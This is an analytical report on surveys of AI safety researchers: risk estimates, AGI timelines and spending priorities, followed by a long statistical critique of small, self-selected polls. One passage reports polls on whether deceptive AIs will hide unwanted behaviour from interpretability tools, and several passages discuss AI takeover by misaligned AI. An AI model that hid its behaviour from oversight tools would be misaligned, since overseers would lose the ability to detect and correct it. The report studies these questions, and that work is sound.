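The estimates vary partly because respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One counted only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survive, which excluded a future in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that shares many of those values. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

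The two halves of the question can produce very different numbers. One commenter under the report put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent, and mostly agreed with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that literal extinction would be about 25 percent likely after a takeover. Together these imply a chance of extinction of

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9 percent.

The same person could therefore answer 35 or 9 percent, depending on whether the pollster asked about losing control or dying out.

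### Closer agreement on dates

The organisers defined AGI as AI that can "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy". A role counted if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used them. The median respondent thought there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033, and the middle half of answers spanned only 2031 to 2036. Several respondents said they would have named an earlier year if the definition had excluded physical work.

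Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. But the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6 percent of the variation in those estimates.

Respondents may have been unsure of their dates even though the dates fell within a narrow range. Each gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and someone who answered 2033 may also have considered 2060 quite possible. A commenter cited the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in January 2026 gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2195.

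The selection of invitees probably narrowed the range too, since people who think AGI is far away have less reason to lead an AI safety organisation. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers more broadly in 2023, the middle half of their estimated dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a stricter standard than 90 percent of roles, but the difference in respondents probably matters more.

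### Whether to spend less on misaligned AI

Respondents also said whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The strongest support was for work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This work averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

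Although the average was slightly negative, people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The median year was 2033, so the second group, which included people who expected AGI as early as 2033, was larger. Those with longer timelines may have thought there was time to deal with neglected problems first, but the organisers did not ask for reasons.

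Respondents who voted for fewer resources for a problem were not necessarily less worried about it. One commenter suggested that some respondents assumed a fixed total, so they had to cut resources for one problem to increase them for another, while others voted to increase everything. One respondent wrote that all the problems deserved much more support and that their answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected.

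Respondents could also name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research was chosen by 15 percent and ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations ranked highest.

Attendees disagreed about whether alignment was going well, which would be one reason to move resources away from technical work. The evidence comes from memos they wrote for the summit, so there is no count of each side. Some thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable.

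Attendees also disagreed about using AI to do alignment research. In their memos, some treated this as a workable strategy, while others questioned whether it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the organisers' report, including its summary of these positions, though the organisers checked the claims by hand.

### One circle of people and its reading list

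A commenter named Jan objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who shared one set of ideas. Jan associated these ideas with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with two shared workplaces, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. Jan said the organisers gave the guests memos by some of this circle's most central figures, polled them, and presented the result as agreement among leaders of the field. Jan guessed that the circle represented about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Several widely read memos had called for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, the problem that then got the highest score.

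The organiser who replied conceded that the event selected for such views, that the agenda and some of the most popular memos emphasised human takeover, and that some people answered after reading the memos. But the organisers soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and those on the risks of aligned AI did well, while some that the organisers had promoted did less well. The organiser also thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but lacked full data.

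The votes are weak evidence against the objection, because a like-minded group would also vote for memos it agreed with. The organisers could test the objection better by comparing early answers with later ones to estimate how much the memos influenced them. Polling the same people twice, as Kestin and Soares did at their Harvard event, would be better still. Their audience's median estimate after the talk was 70 percent, far above the summit's, but their question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, while summit respondents could allow for governments stepping in.

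The objection casts more doubt on the spending priorities than on the risk estimates. Memos about human takeover could easily have raised that problem's score, but the group's estimates of the overall risk range from 5 to 95 percent, so its members have not settled on a common view.

Another commenter listed five groups outside the one Jan described: MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of safety, and Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. MIRI's staff gave very high estimates in 2021, so having too few of them at the summit would lower its average, while having too few academics would probably raise it. The commenter was more concerned that a meeting of this size mixes a few influential thinkers with many other people, so its average does not reflect the views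 of "leaders".

### The 2021 and 2026 answers side by side

Bensinger's second question is the closer match to the summit's, because his first was about the effect of doing too little safety research.

| | 2021 poll, question 2 | 2026 summit survey |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Value of the future "drastically less than it could have been" | "Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" |
| Cause | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | None stated |
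| Time limit | None | Before 2100 |
| Respondents | 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk | 59 summit attendees who agreed to publication |
| Median | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 40% | 34% |
| Range | About 2–98% | 5–95% |

These differences push the answers in opposite directions. The time limit should lower the 2026 figures, though probably not by much, since every respondent gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2045. Leaving the cause open should raise them, because respondents could include a nuclear war or pandemic unrelated to misaligned AI. The change of outcome could raise or lower them. Some people would count a pleasant future run by AI as disempowerment but not as a drastic loss of value. Others would see a drastic loss in a future where people stayed in control but achieved little of what they could have.

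The mix of respondents matters at least as much. The five known MIRI respondents in the 2021 poll account for most of the apparent fall in the mean. Without them, the 2021 mean is 35 percent, almost the same as the summit's 34.

The direction of change depends on which earlier poll is used. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the August 2020 poll, respondents also estimated the risk over the next 50 years, which is closer to the summit's time limit. Their median was 5 percent and their mean 12. Concern appears to have risen fivefold from that median but fallen by a sixth from Bensinger's poll, though neither earlier result is directly comparable with the summit's.

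In all three polls, the typical respondent took the risk seriously but thought a catastrophe less likely than not. Although ChatGPT, reasoning models and capable agents appeared between the first poll and the last, the median estimate among people chosen for their work on the risk did not move close to 0% or 100%.

Even this conclusion is limited because anyone who considers the risk negligible is unlikely to be invited to a summit on existential security. The lowest estimate at the summit was 5 percent. By contrast, in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, the twentieth of experts and superforecasters with the lowest estimates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below one in a million.

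The estimates appear slightly less spread out in 2026 than in 2021. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points in 2026, while a rough calculation from the grouped 2021 answers gives about 28. Nine of the 59 summit respondents (15 percent) gave an estimate of 70 percent or more, compared with at least nine (21 percent) of the 43 people who gave single numbers in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*.

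Dellsén's test of credence-consensus also suggests closer agreement at the 2026 summit than in 2021. The lowest summit answer was 5 percent and the median was 25, so at least 30 of the 59 people (51 percent) answered between 5 and 25 percent. In 2021, no 20-point range held more than 18 of the 43 answers (42 percent).

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the time limit or the guest list could also have produced them. Even larger differences would not show convergence, because the two groups were not samples of the same population.

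### Hiding from interpretability tools

In CaML's 2026 polls, 84 percent of forum voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, but the panel's average answer was only +0.4.

The two figures are different kinds of measure. On the scale from −5 to +5, a forum voter who chose +1 counts as much towards the 84 percent as one who chose +5.

The panel's lean near zero could also come from opposing answers that cancel out, rather than from neutral panellists. The standard deviation on this scale can be at most 5, when half the group chooses −5 and the other half +5, and the panel's was 2.6. If seven of the 14 had answered +3 and the other seven −2, the lean would have been +0.5 and the standard deviation 2.5, close to the real figures.

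CaML had also told people to treat their level of agreement as their confidence that a statement was true, so the forum result means that 84 percent thought it more likely than not that deceptive AIs will be able to hide such behaviour. In its write-up, CaML reports this as the stronger claim that deceptive AIs will evade the tools.

The 15 statements received 1,444 votes, an average of about 96 each. One person could vote on all of them, so the total is not the number of voters.

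Howie Lempel, a commenter, objected to the make-up of the panel. By Lempel's count, about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually focused on suffering. Lempel argued that nobody would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on such subjects, and that a caveat at the end of the post understated the problem. CaML called the criticism fair and offered to put the caveat at the top, but said it helped to have people who had thought deeply about the field.

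The panel's make-up probably affected some answers more than others. The panel leaned towards agreeing (+1.2) that extra work on s-risks is worth more than extra work on existential risks, while the forum leaned towards disagreeing (−1.2). Specialists in animal welfare have no obvious reason to lean either way on interpretability tools, but few of them are experts on the tools. One panellist, Raphael Sarfati, worked at the interpretability company Goodfire.

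CaML ran two sets of polls, and its published report covers only the second. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) posted the first set on 16 June. It had seven statements on subjects such as whether aligning AI to humans would prevent moral catastrophes for animals. The second set, with 15 statements, followed a month later. The panel answered 14 of these, because only forum users saw the one about compassion. CaML's announcement mentioned 15 panellists, but the report names 14.

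The clearest example of an ambiguous statement, from the first set, is that robust alignment "requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". Michael Dickens, who later served on the panel, called this the wrong question because he did not expect any current approach to work. Brazilek explained that people should disagree if they thought later training was sufficient or if they thought the field needed a new paradigm. Optimists and pessimists about today's methods would therefore both disagree with the statement.

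CaML added clarifying footnotes to the second set, but voters still interpreted words such as "suffering" and "neglected" differently. The middle of the scale was also ambiguous, since a voter who chose it could have judged the chances to be even or had no view.

### Later in 2026

Later surveys covered broader groups than safety researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which collected responses between 19 May and 10 June, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters. In the institute's earlier tournament, superforecasters had thought extinction much less likely than experts did, so they seem to doubt the most extreme outcomes rather than serious harm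 from AI in general.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, covered how severe various risks are and who should take responsibility for them. It did not cover which remedies would work, so it can't help resolve the summit's dispute about alignment.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Most alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey also wanted a pause or dramatic slowdown. Support for slowing down therefore extends beyond safety specialists, though the two surveys can't show whether it has grown.

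Some safety researchers also issued public warnings in September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". An answer of exactly 10 percent would have been in the lowest quarter of answers at the summit, but Nanda's estimate covered only extinction.

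## How few answers and self-selection limit the results

Two kinds of error affect surveys of alignment and NLP researchers. Chance error comes from who happens to answer, and it shrinks as more people respond. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't, and recruiting more people in the same way does not reduce it. A published margin of error normally covers only chance error.

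### Chance error

In the 2021 poll by Bensinger, 11 of 19 researchers put the risk from too little safety research above 10 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved such a figure. If someone drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true share. The textbook formula, for a share p among n respondents, is

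p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 11 of 19 it gives 36 to 80 percent. But Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this formula often misses the truth more than 5 percent of the time. When the true share is one half, its intervals contain that share 95.1 percent of the time with 17 respondents, 90.4 percent with 18 and still only 91.9 percent with 40. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either the Wilson interval or a very similar alternative. The Wilson interval is

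(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The extra terms pull the middle of the interval towards one half, most strongly when n is small. For 11 of 19,

(0.579 + 0.101 ± 0.244) / 1.202 ≈ 0.36 to 0.77.

Bensinger had predicted at least 80 percent. The textbook interval just includes that figure, while the Wilson interval ends below it. A third method, which tends to give wider intervals, produces the range quoted earlier, from about a third to four fifths. The result is therefore weak evidence against the forecast.

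These formulas assume a population much larger than the sample. When n people answer from a small population of N, the chance error is multiplied by √((N − n) / (N − 1)). For the 44 people who answered out of about 117, this factor is 0.79, so intervals for the whole group should be about a fifth narrower.

Chance matters much less in the 2022 NLP survey. The 17 percent who agreed that scaling would be enough has a margin of

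1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 / 327) ≈ 0.04,

or 4 points either way. The margin would be about 4.5 points if a fifth of the 327 had declined to take a side, which is more than actually did. Luck cannot explain a 30-point gap between that result and what respondents predicted. The larger worry is the other 95 percent of the field.

### The worst case

Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that analysts can calculate how far missing answers could move a result without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. Statisticians often call the two ends of this range Manski bounds. If a share r of the population answered and a share m of those agreed, the true level of agreement lies between

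m × r and m × r + (1 − r).

The lower bound supposes that everyone who did not answer disagreed, and the upper bound that they all agreed. In the NLP survey r was 327 / 6,323, or 0.052, so the bounds are

0.17 × 0.052 ≈ 0.01 and 0.01 + 0.948 ≈ 0.96.

Without further information, support for the scaling statement could be anything from about 1 to 96 percent. For any question, the width of the range equals the share of people who did not answer.

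| Survey | Answered | Width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk scenarios, 2020 | 75 of 135 | 44 points |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 of about 117 | 62 points |
| NLP researchers, 2022 | 327 of 6,323 | 95 points |
| Field | 111 of 1,090 | 90 points |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 of 515 | 90 points |

The two smallest polls in the first three rows did better by this measure than the largest, because they reached a larger share of the people they were meant to describe.

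Political polls have the same problem. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) reanalyzes a New York Times poll of 1,532 American voters from the summer of 2024. About 1.4 percent of those the pollsters tried to reach had answered. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumptions about the voters who didn't answer, the estimate became 50.1 percent, with a margin of error of 49.3 points.

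No one believes an American election could be that lopsided, and the bounds for the NLP survey are too pessimistic for a similar reason. The upper bound requires all 5,996 researchers who didn't answer to agree with a statement that five sixths of respondents rejected. Many of them never saw the survey, so their silence doesn't indicate an opinion. The bounds are useful because they separate what the answers establish by themselves from what depends on assumptions about everyone else.

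### How a slight tendency distorts a result

A more realistic calculation asks how strongly people's willingness to answer goes along with their opinion. Give everyone in the population a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they did not, then a second 1 or 0 for whether they agree with the statement. Let ρ be the correlation between the two. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved that the error in the survey's percentage is exactly

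ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ,

where f is the share of the population who answered and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. For a yes-or-no question σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share who agree.

In the NLP survey the middle term is 4.3, so it magnifies even a weak correlation. If ρ is 0.05 in either direction, the 327 answers are worth a random sample of about

f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ² = (327 / 5,996) / 0.0025 ≈ 22 people.

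The typical error would then be about 8 points, compared with 2 points for 327 people chosen at random. Doubling the number of volunteers without changing ρ would make them equivalent to a random sample of only 46 people, but the published margin of error would fall from 4 points to 3, making the result look more precise. Meng warns that more data makes people surer of wrong conclusions.

Even a correlation as small as 0.05 between supporting scaling and answering the survey corresponds to a noticeable difference in response rates. If supporters were less likely to answer, true support would be about 26 percent, with 3.3 percent of supporters and 5.8 percent of opponents answering. If supporters were more likely to answer, true support would be about 10 percent.

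Nobody can work out ρ from the survey alone, since everyone in the sample answered. Meng estimated it for the 2016 American presidential election by comparing a large survey with the actual vote. For Trump voters it was about −0.005, a tenth of the value used above. Even that made 2.3 million answers, from 1 percent of eligible voters, only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The same correlation would shift the NLP result by less than one percentage point. For a given ρ, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population, so it is smaller for a field of a few thousand researchers than for an electorate. But self-selection may be much stronger in a survey advertised on Twitter, and there is no vote of all NLP researchers to compare the survey with.

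The correlation is also hard to picture, so a simpler calculation uses odds, the number who agree divided by the number who disagree. If opponents are k times as likely to answer as supporters, the true odds are k times the sample odds. The sample odds on scaling are 17 / 83, or 0.205, which gives the following results.

| Opponents' likelihood of answering, compared with supporters' | True support for the scaling statement |
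|---|---|
| The same | 17% |
| 1.5 times | 24% |
| 2 times | 29% |
| 3 times | 38% |
| 5 times | 51% |

The majority against the statement would disappear only if opponents were nearly five times as likely to answer as supporters. That seems unlikely for a questionnaire with 32 statements on topics from peer review to carbon emissions. Much smaller differences in response rates could erase other majorities. Fifty-eight percent of respondents thought AGI should be a significant priority, but the true figure would be 50 percent if supporters were 1.4 times as likely to answer as opponents. Fifty-one percent thought a text-only model could understand language, which is consistent with a modest majority on either side.

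Neither method allows for misunderstood questions, which even a perfect response rate would not cure.

### Evidence about the people who did not answer

An analyst who has some reason to limit how different the missing people are can narrow the bounds considerably. Dominitz and Manski work through several such limits. If support among those who did not answer lies within δ of support among those who did, the true figure lies within

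δ × (1 − r)

of the survey's result. With a limit of 10 points, support for scaling in the NLP field would be between about 7.5 and 26.5 percent. The difficulty is in justifying the 10.

Weighting the answers, the usual remedy, does not by itself correct for self-selection. Students were 35 percent of respondents to the NLP survey but 53 percent of ACL members, so an analyst could give each student's answer more weight. But Dominitz and Manski show that when nothing is known about nonrespondents' opinions, knowing respondents' backgrounds does not narrow the bounds on the opinions of the whole group.

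Information about recruitment could help more. Michael and colleagues asked respondents how they had heard of the survey. Besides Twitter, respondents cited sources including an email to ACL members (21 percent) and word of mouth (15 percent). In a separate question, 21 percent said they rarely or never used Twitter for research. If people recruited in different ways gave similar answers about scaling, it would be less likely that the choice of where to advertise had biased the results. If their answers differed sharply, readers could at least see which way the results might be skewed. This comparison would still leave out people who didn't respond.

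The most direct way to test for self-selection is to go back to people who ignored the invitation. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did this in an early survey of AI experts, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely, or a confused idea, would refuse to take part. One keynote speaker at a conference they surveyed had written back that the questionnaire was biased and showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by personal email and received three answers. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average respondent in their group. Müller and Bostrom had feared the opposite, but they acknowledged that three answers were too few to judge by. The 25 who still did not answer may have included the most determined sceptics.

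A follow-up of non-respondents has to reach most of the people it pursues. Suppose the NLP organisers had chosen 100 non-respondents at random, and 60 had answered, 18 of whom agreed about scaling. Ignoring sampling error, support among all non-respondents would then be between 18 percent, if the 40 still missing all disagreed, and 58 percent, if they all agreed. Support in the whole field would be between 18 and 56 percent. If 90 had answered and 27 had agreed, the range for the whole field would be 26 to 36 percent. The organisers could learn more from those 90 answers than from another thousand volunteers.

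### Seven safety researchers and three raters

Results for subgroups can rest on very few people. Field does not give the number of safety researchers behind the average ratings, but the averages imply there were seven. When seven people rate a statement from 1 to 5, their average must be a multiple of one seventh. All nine averages for safety researchers fit this pattern (1.29 is 9/7, 1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7, for example). Fourteen people could produce the same averages only if all nine of their rating totals happened to be even, which has a chance of about 1 in 500. The averages for industry researchers, by contrast, are multiples of one fourteenth.

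The published breakdown of respondents by job is 66.3 percent academics, 16.3 percent industry researchers, 9.3 percent safety researchers and 8.1 percent others. These shares match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, so about 25 of the 111 respondents probably never gave their job. One of the eight safety researchers may have skipped the ratings.

In a group of seven, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 raises the average by 4/7, or 0.57. That is more than the half-point gap between safety researchers and academics on whether future AIs will be mere tools, but much less than the 1.7-point gap on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. One unusual respondent could not have caused the larger gap, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But most of the seven or eight safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, where they had probably read the same material and talked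 to each other, so their answers are good evidence about that programme but much weaker evidence about safety researchers elsewhere.

The ranking of research areas by O'Brien and colleagues is even more sensitive. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If one of them had answered 3, the average would have been 4.33 and the area's promise score would have been

4.33 × 4.25 ≈ 18.4,

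down from 21.25. The area would have dropped from first place to sixth. If one of the three had skipped the question, it would have vanished from the ranking, because O'Brien and colleagues excluded any area with two or fewer ratings on either question. By contrast, 16 people rated the detection of hidden capabilities. The same change by one of them would have lowered its score by only half a point, from 18.6 to 18.1.

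Areas with few raters are also more likely to rank at the top or bottom, because three people are far more likely than 16 to all answer 5. Four of the top five areas had only three or four raters for each question, and the two areas with the most raters came sixth and fourteenth. A funder who looks only at the top of the list therefore sees the results most influenced by luck. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional. Broad patterns, such as the preference for evaluations over theory, deserve more trust than any single area's rank.

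### Telling a change of opinion from luck

Two polls each have their own chance error, so a comparison between them is less certain than either result alone. A difference between two independent random samples stands out from chance, at the usual 95 percent level, if it exceeds

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With 50 respondents in each poll and shares near one half, this is

1.96 × √(0.005 + 0.005) ≈ 0.20.

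Measured agreement would have to rise from about 40 to 60 percent between two such polls before anyone could be confident that opinion had changed. Even if opinion did shift by 20 points, the polls would fail to detect it about half the time because of chance.

| Respondents in each poll | Observed change needed to stand out | True change that polls would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|
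| 25 | 28 points | 40 points |
| 50 | 20 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 10 points |

The polls of people who work on AI risk are in the first few rows of the table. The share of respondents who put the risk at 70 percent or more was about 6 points lower at the 2026 summit than in Bensinger's poll. Even if the two polls had asked the same questions and invited the same groups, the difference would have had to be about 15 points to distinguish it from chance.

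A change in spread is also hard to detect in small groups. For answers that roughly follow a bell curve, the margin on the ratio of two standard deviations is approximately

1.96 × √(1 / (2(n₁ − 1)) + 1 / (2(n₂ − 1))),

on a logarithmic scale. With 43 and 59 respondents this is 0.28, so the standard deviation would have had to fall from 28 points in 2021 to about 21 in 2026. It was 24. Estimates of AI risk do not follow a bell curve very closely, so this is only a rough guide, but polls of this size could miss a substantial narrowing of opinion.

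Asking the same people twice is much more efficient, because everyone who gives the same answer both times drops out of the comparison. Suppose that six members of a panel of 50 switch from disagreeing to agreeing and nobody switches the other way. If switches in each direction were equally likely, the chance of so one-sided a result would be

2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3 percent.

A 12-point change in a panel can therefore stand out where two separate polls would need 20.

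### Who counts as an alignment researcher

The most basic problem with polls of alignment researchers is that there is no agreed list of such researchers, and more responses would not solve it. Manski's bounds and Meng's formula both require the size of the population. For NLP researchers, that size comes from a public rule about recent papers. Anyone can apply the rule and get the same 6,323 names, though it may leave out newcomers or people in industry who rarely publish.

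Surveyors have each used their own criteria for who counts as an alignment researcher. AE Studio let people decide for themselves whether they qualified, and the summit's organisers polled the people they had invited. O'Brien and colleagues started with researchers whose papers they had chosen as examples of each research area. Bensinger left much of the decision to a contact at each organisation. The contact at the Future of Humanity Institute deliberately sent the poll to a broad group and thought five to eight recipients might not really count. The contact at the Center for Human-Compatible AI gave the number of recipients from memory.

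The boundary affects the results. In AE Studio's survey, about 55 percent of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause or dramatic slowdown, compared with about 75 percent of those who had not. If only published authors count, the answer is 55 percent. If the field has three unpublished researchers for every published one, it is

0.25 × 55 + 0.75 × 75 = 70 percent.

The 15-point difference is larger than the survey's margin of error, which is about 9 points for 125 people. Collecting ten times as many answers would reduce the margin to about 3 points but would not help determine which percentage is right.

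Readers also can't judge how much self-selection matters without knowing the size of the field. Suppose again that ρ is 0.05. If the field had 300 members when AE Studio ran its survey, a correlation that weak would be no larger than those that arise by chance in random samples, and the 125 answers would be about as informative as 125 from a random sample. If the field had 1,000 members, they would be about as informative as 57 from a random sample.

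### What small polls can establish

A small poll can show that an opinion exists within a group, whatever the people who didn't answer think. On Bensinger's second question, 14 people put the risk below 20 percent and 6 put it at 80 percent or more. Even if none of the other recipients shared either view, 12 percent of the 117 recipients held the first and 5 percent the second. The poll therefore established that people who worked on long-term AI risk, some of them in the same organisations, disagreed profoundly about how large the risk was, but not how many held each view.

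The reverse inference is weaker. None of the 59 respondents at the 2026 summit put the risk below 5 percent. If they had been a random sample, the Wilson interval for 0 of 59 would still run up to

1.96² / (59 + 1.96²) ≈ 6 percent,

so as many as one in 16 people in the wider group could have held that view. Since the guests were not a random sample, the true share could be much larger.

Small polls can also show that a question is flawed, as the comments on Bensinger's poll did. Even a few answers can disprove a sweeping claim about a field, such as that every alignment researcher favours a pause, or that none do.

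### What a better survey would need

Surveyors first need to publish a rule for who belongs to the field. It could include people with a certain number of alignment papers or technical forum posts in the past three years, along with research staff at named organisations. No rule would please everyone, so surveyors should record which criteria each person meets, which would let readers who prefer a narrower definition recalculate the results. Surveyors would need to publish only the rule and the number of people who satisfy it, not their names.

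A survey invitation should give people with strong opinions no special reason to accept. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey that came close to this. In May 2024 its organisers emailed authors from leading machine-learning conferences and journals, offered each the equivalent of $50 and said only that the survey was about AI. Of the recipients, 6.2 percent took part, a lower rate than in Field's survey. But people could not decide whether to begin based on their views about AI consciousness, because they did not know it was the subject. Of the 582 who began, 502 finished. People who dislike AI surveys may still have stayed away.

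Alignment research is small enough for surveyors to do better than that. The organisers of the 2020 poll got answers from 56 percent of the 135 people they approached. Suppose that a future list has 600 names and that 60 percent answer. The surveyors then choose 60 of the 240 who did not, pursue them by phone or in person and get answers from 45. The share still missing is

0.40 × 0.25 = 10 percent,

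so the worst-case range would be 10 points wide, plus about 5 points either way for chance. That would be far more informative than any poll of the field so far.

To measure change, the surveyors would have to repeat the wording exactly and define terms such as "existing techniques" by date. They should also ask the same people again, but a returning panel gradually stops resembling a field full of newcomers, so each round would need a fresh sample too.

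Linking one person's answers across several years conflicts with the anonymity that most of these polls promised. O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents had favoured their own research areas, because the survey was anonymous. An independent organisation could hold the key that connects names to answers and give researchers only coded data. In a field of a few hundred people, though, an employer and a job title may be enough to identify someone, so the published data would have to leave out some details that are useful for comparing subgroups.
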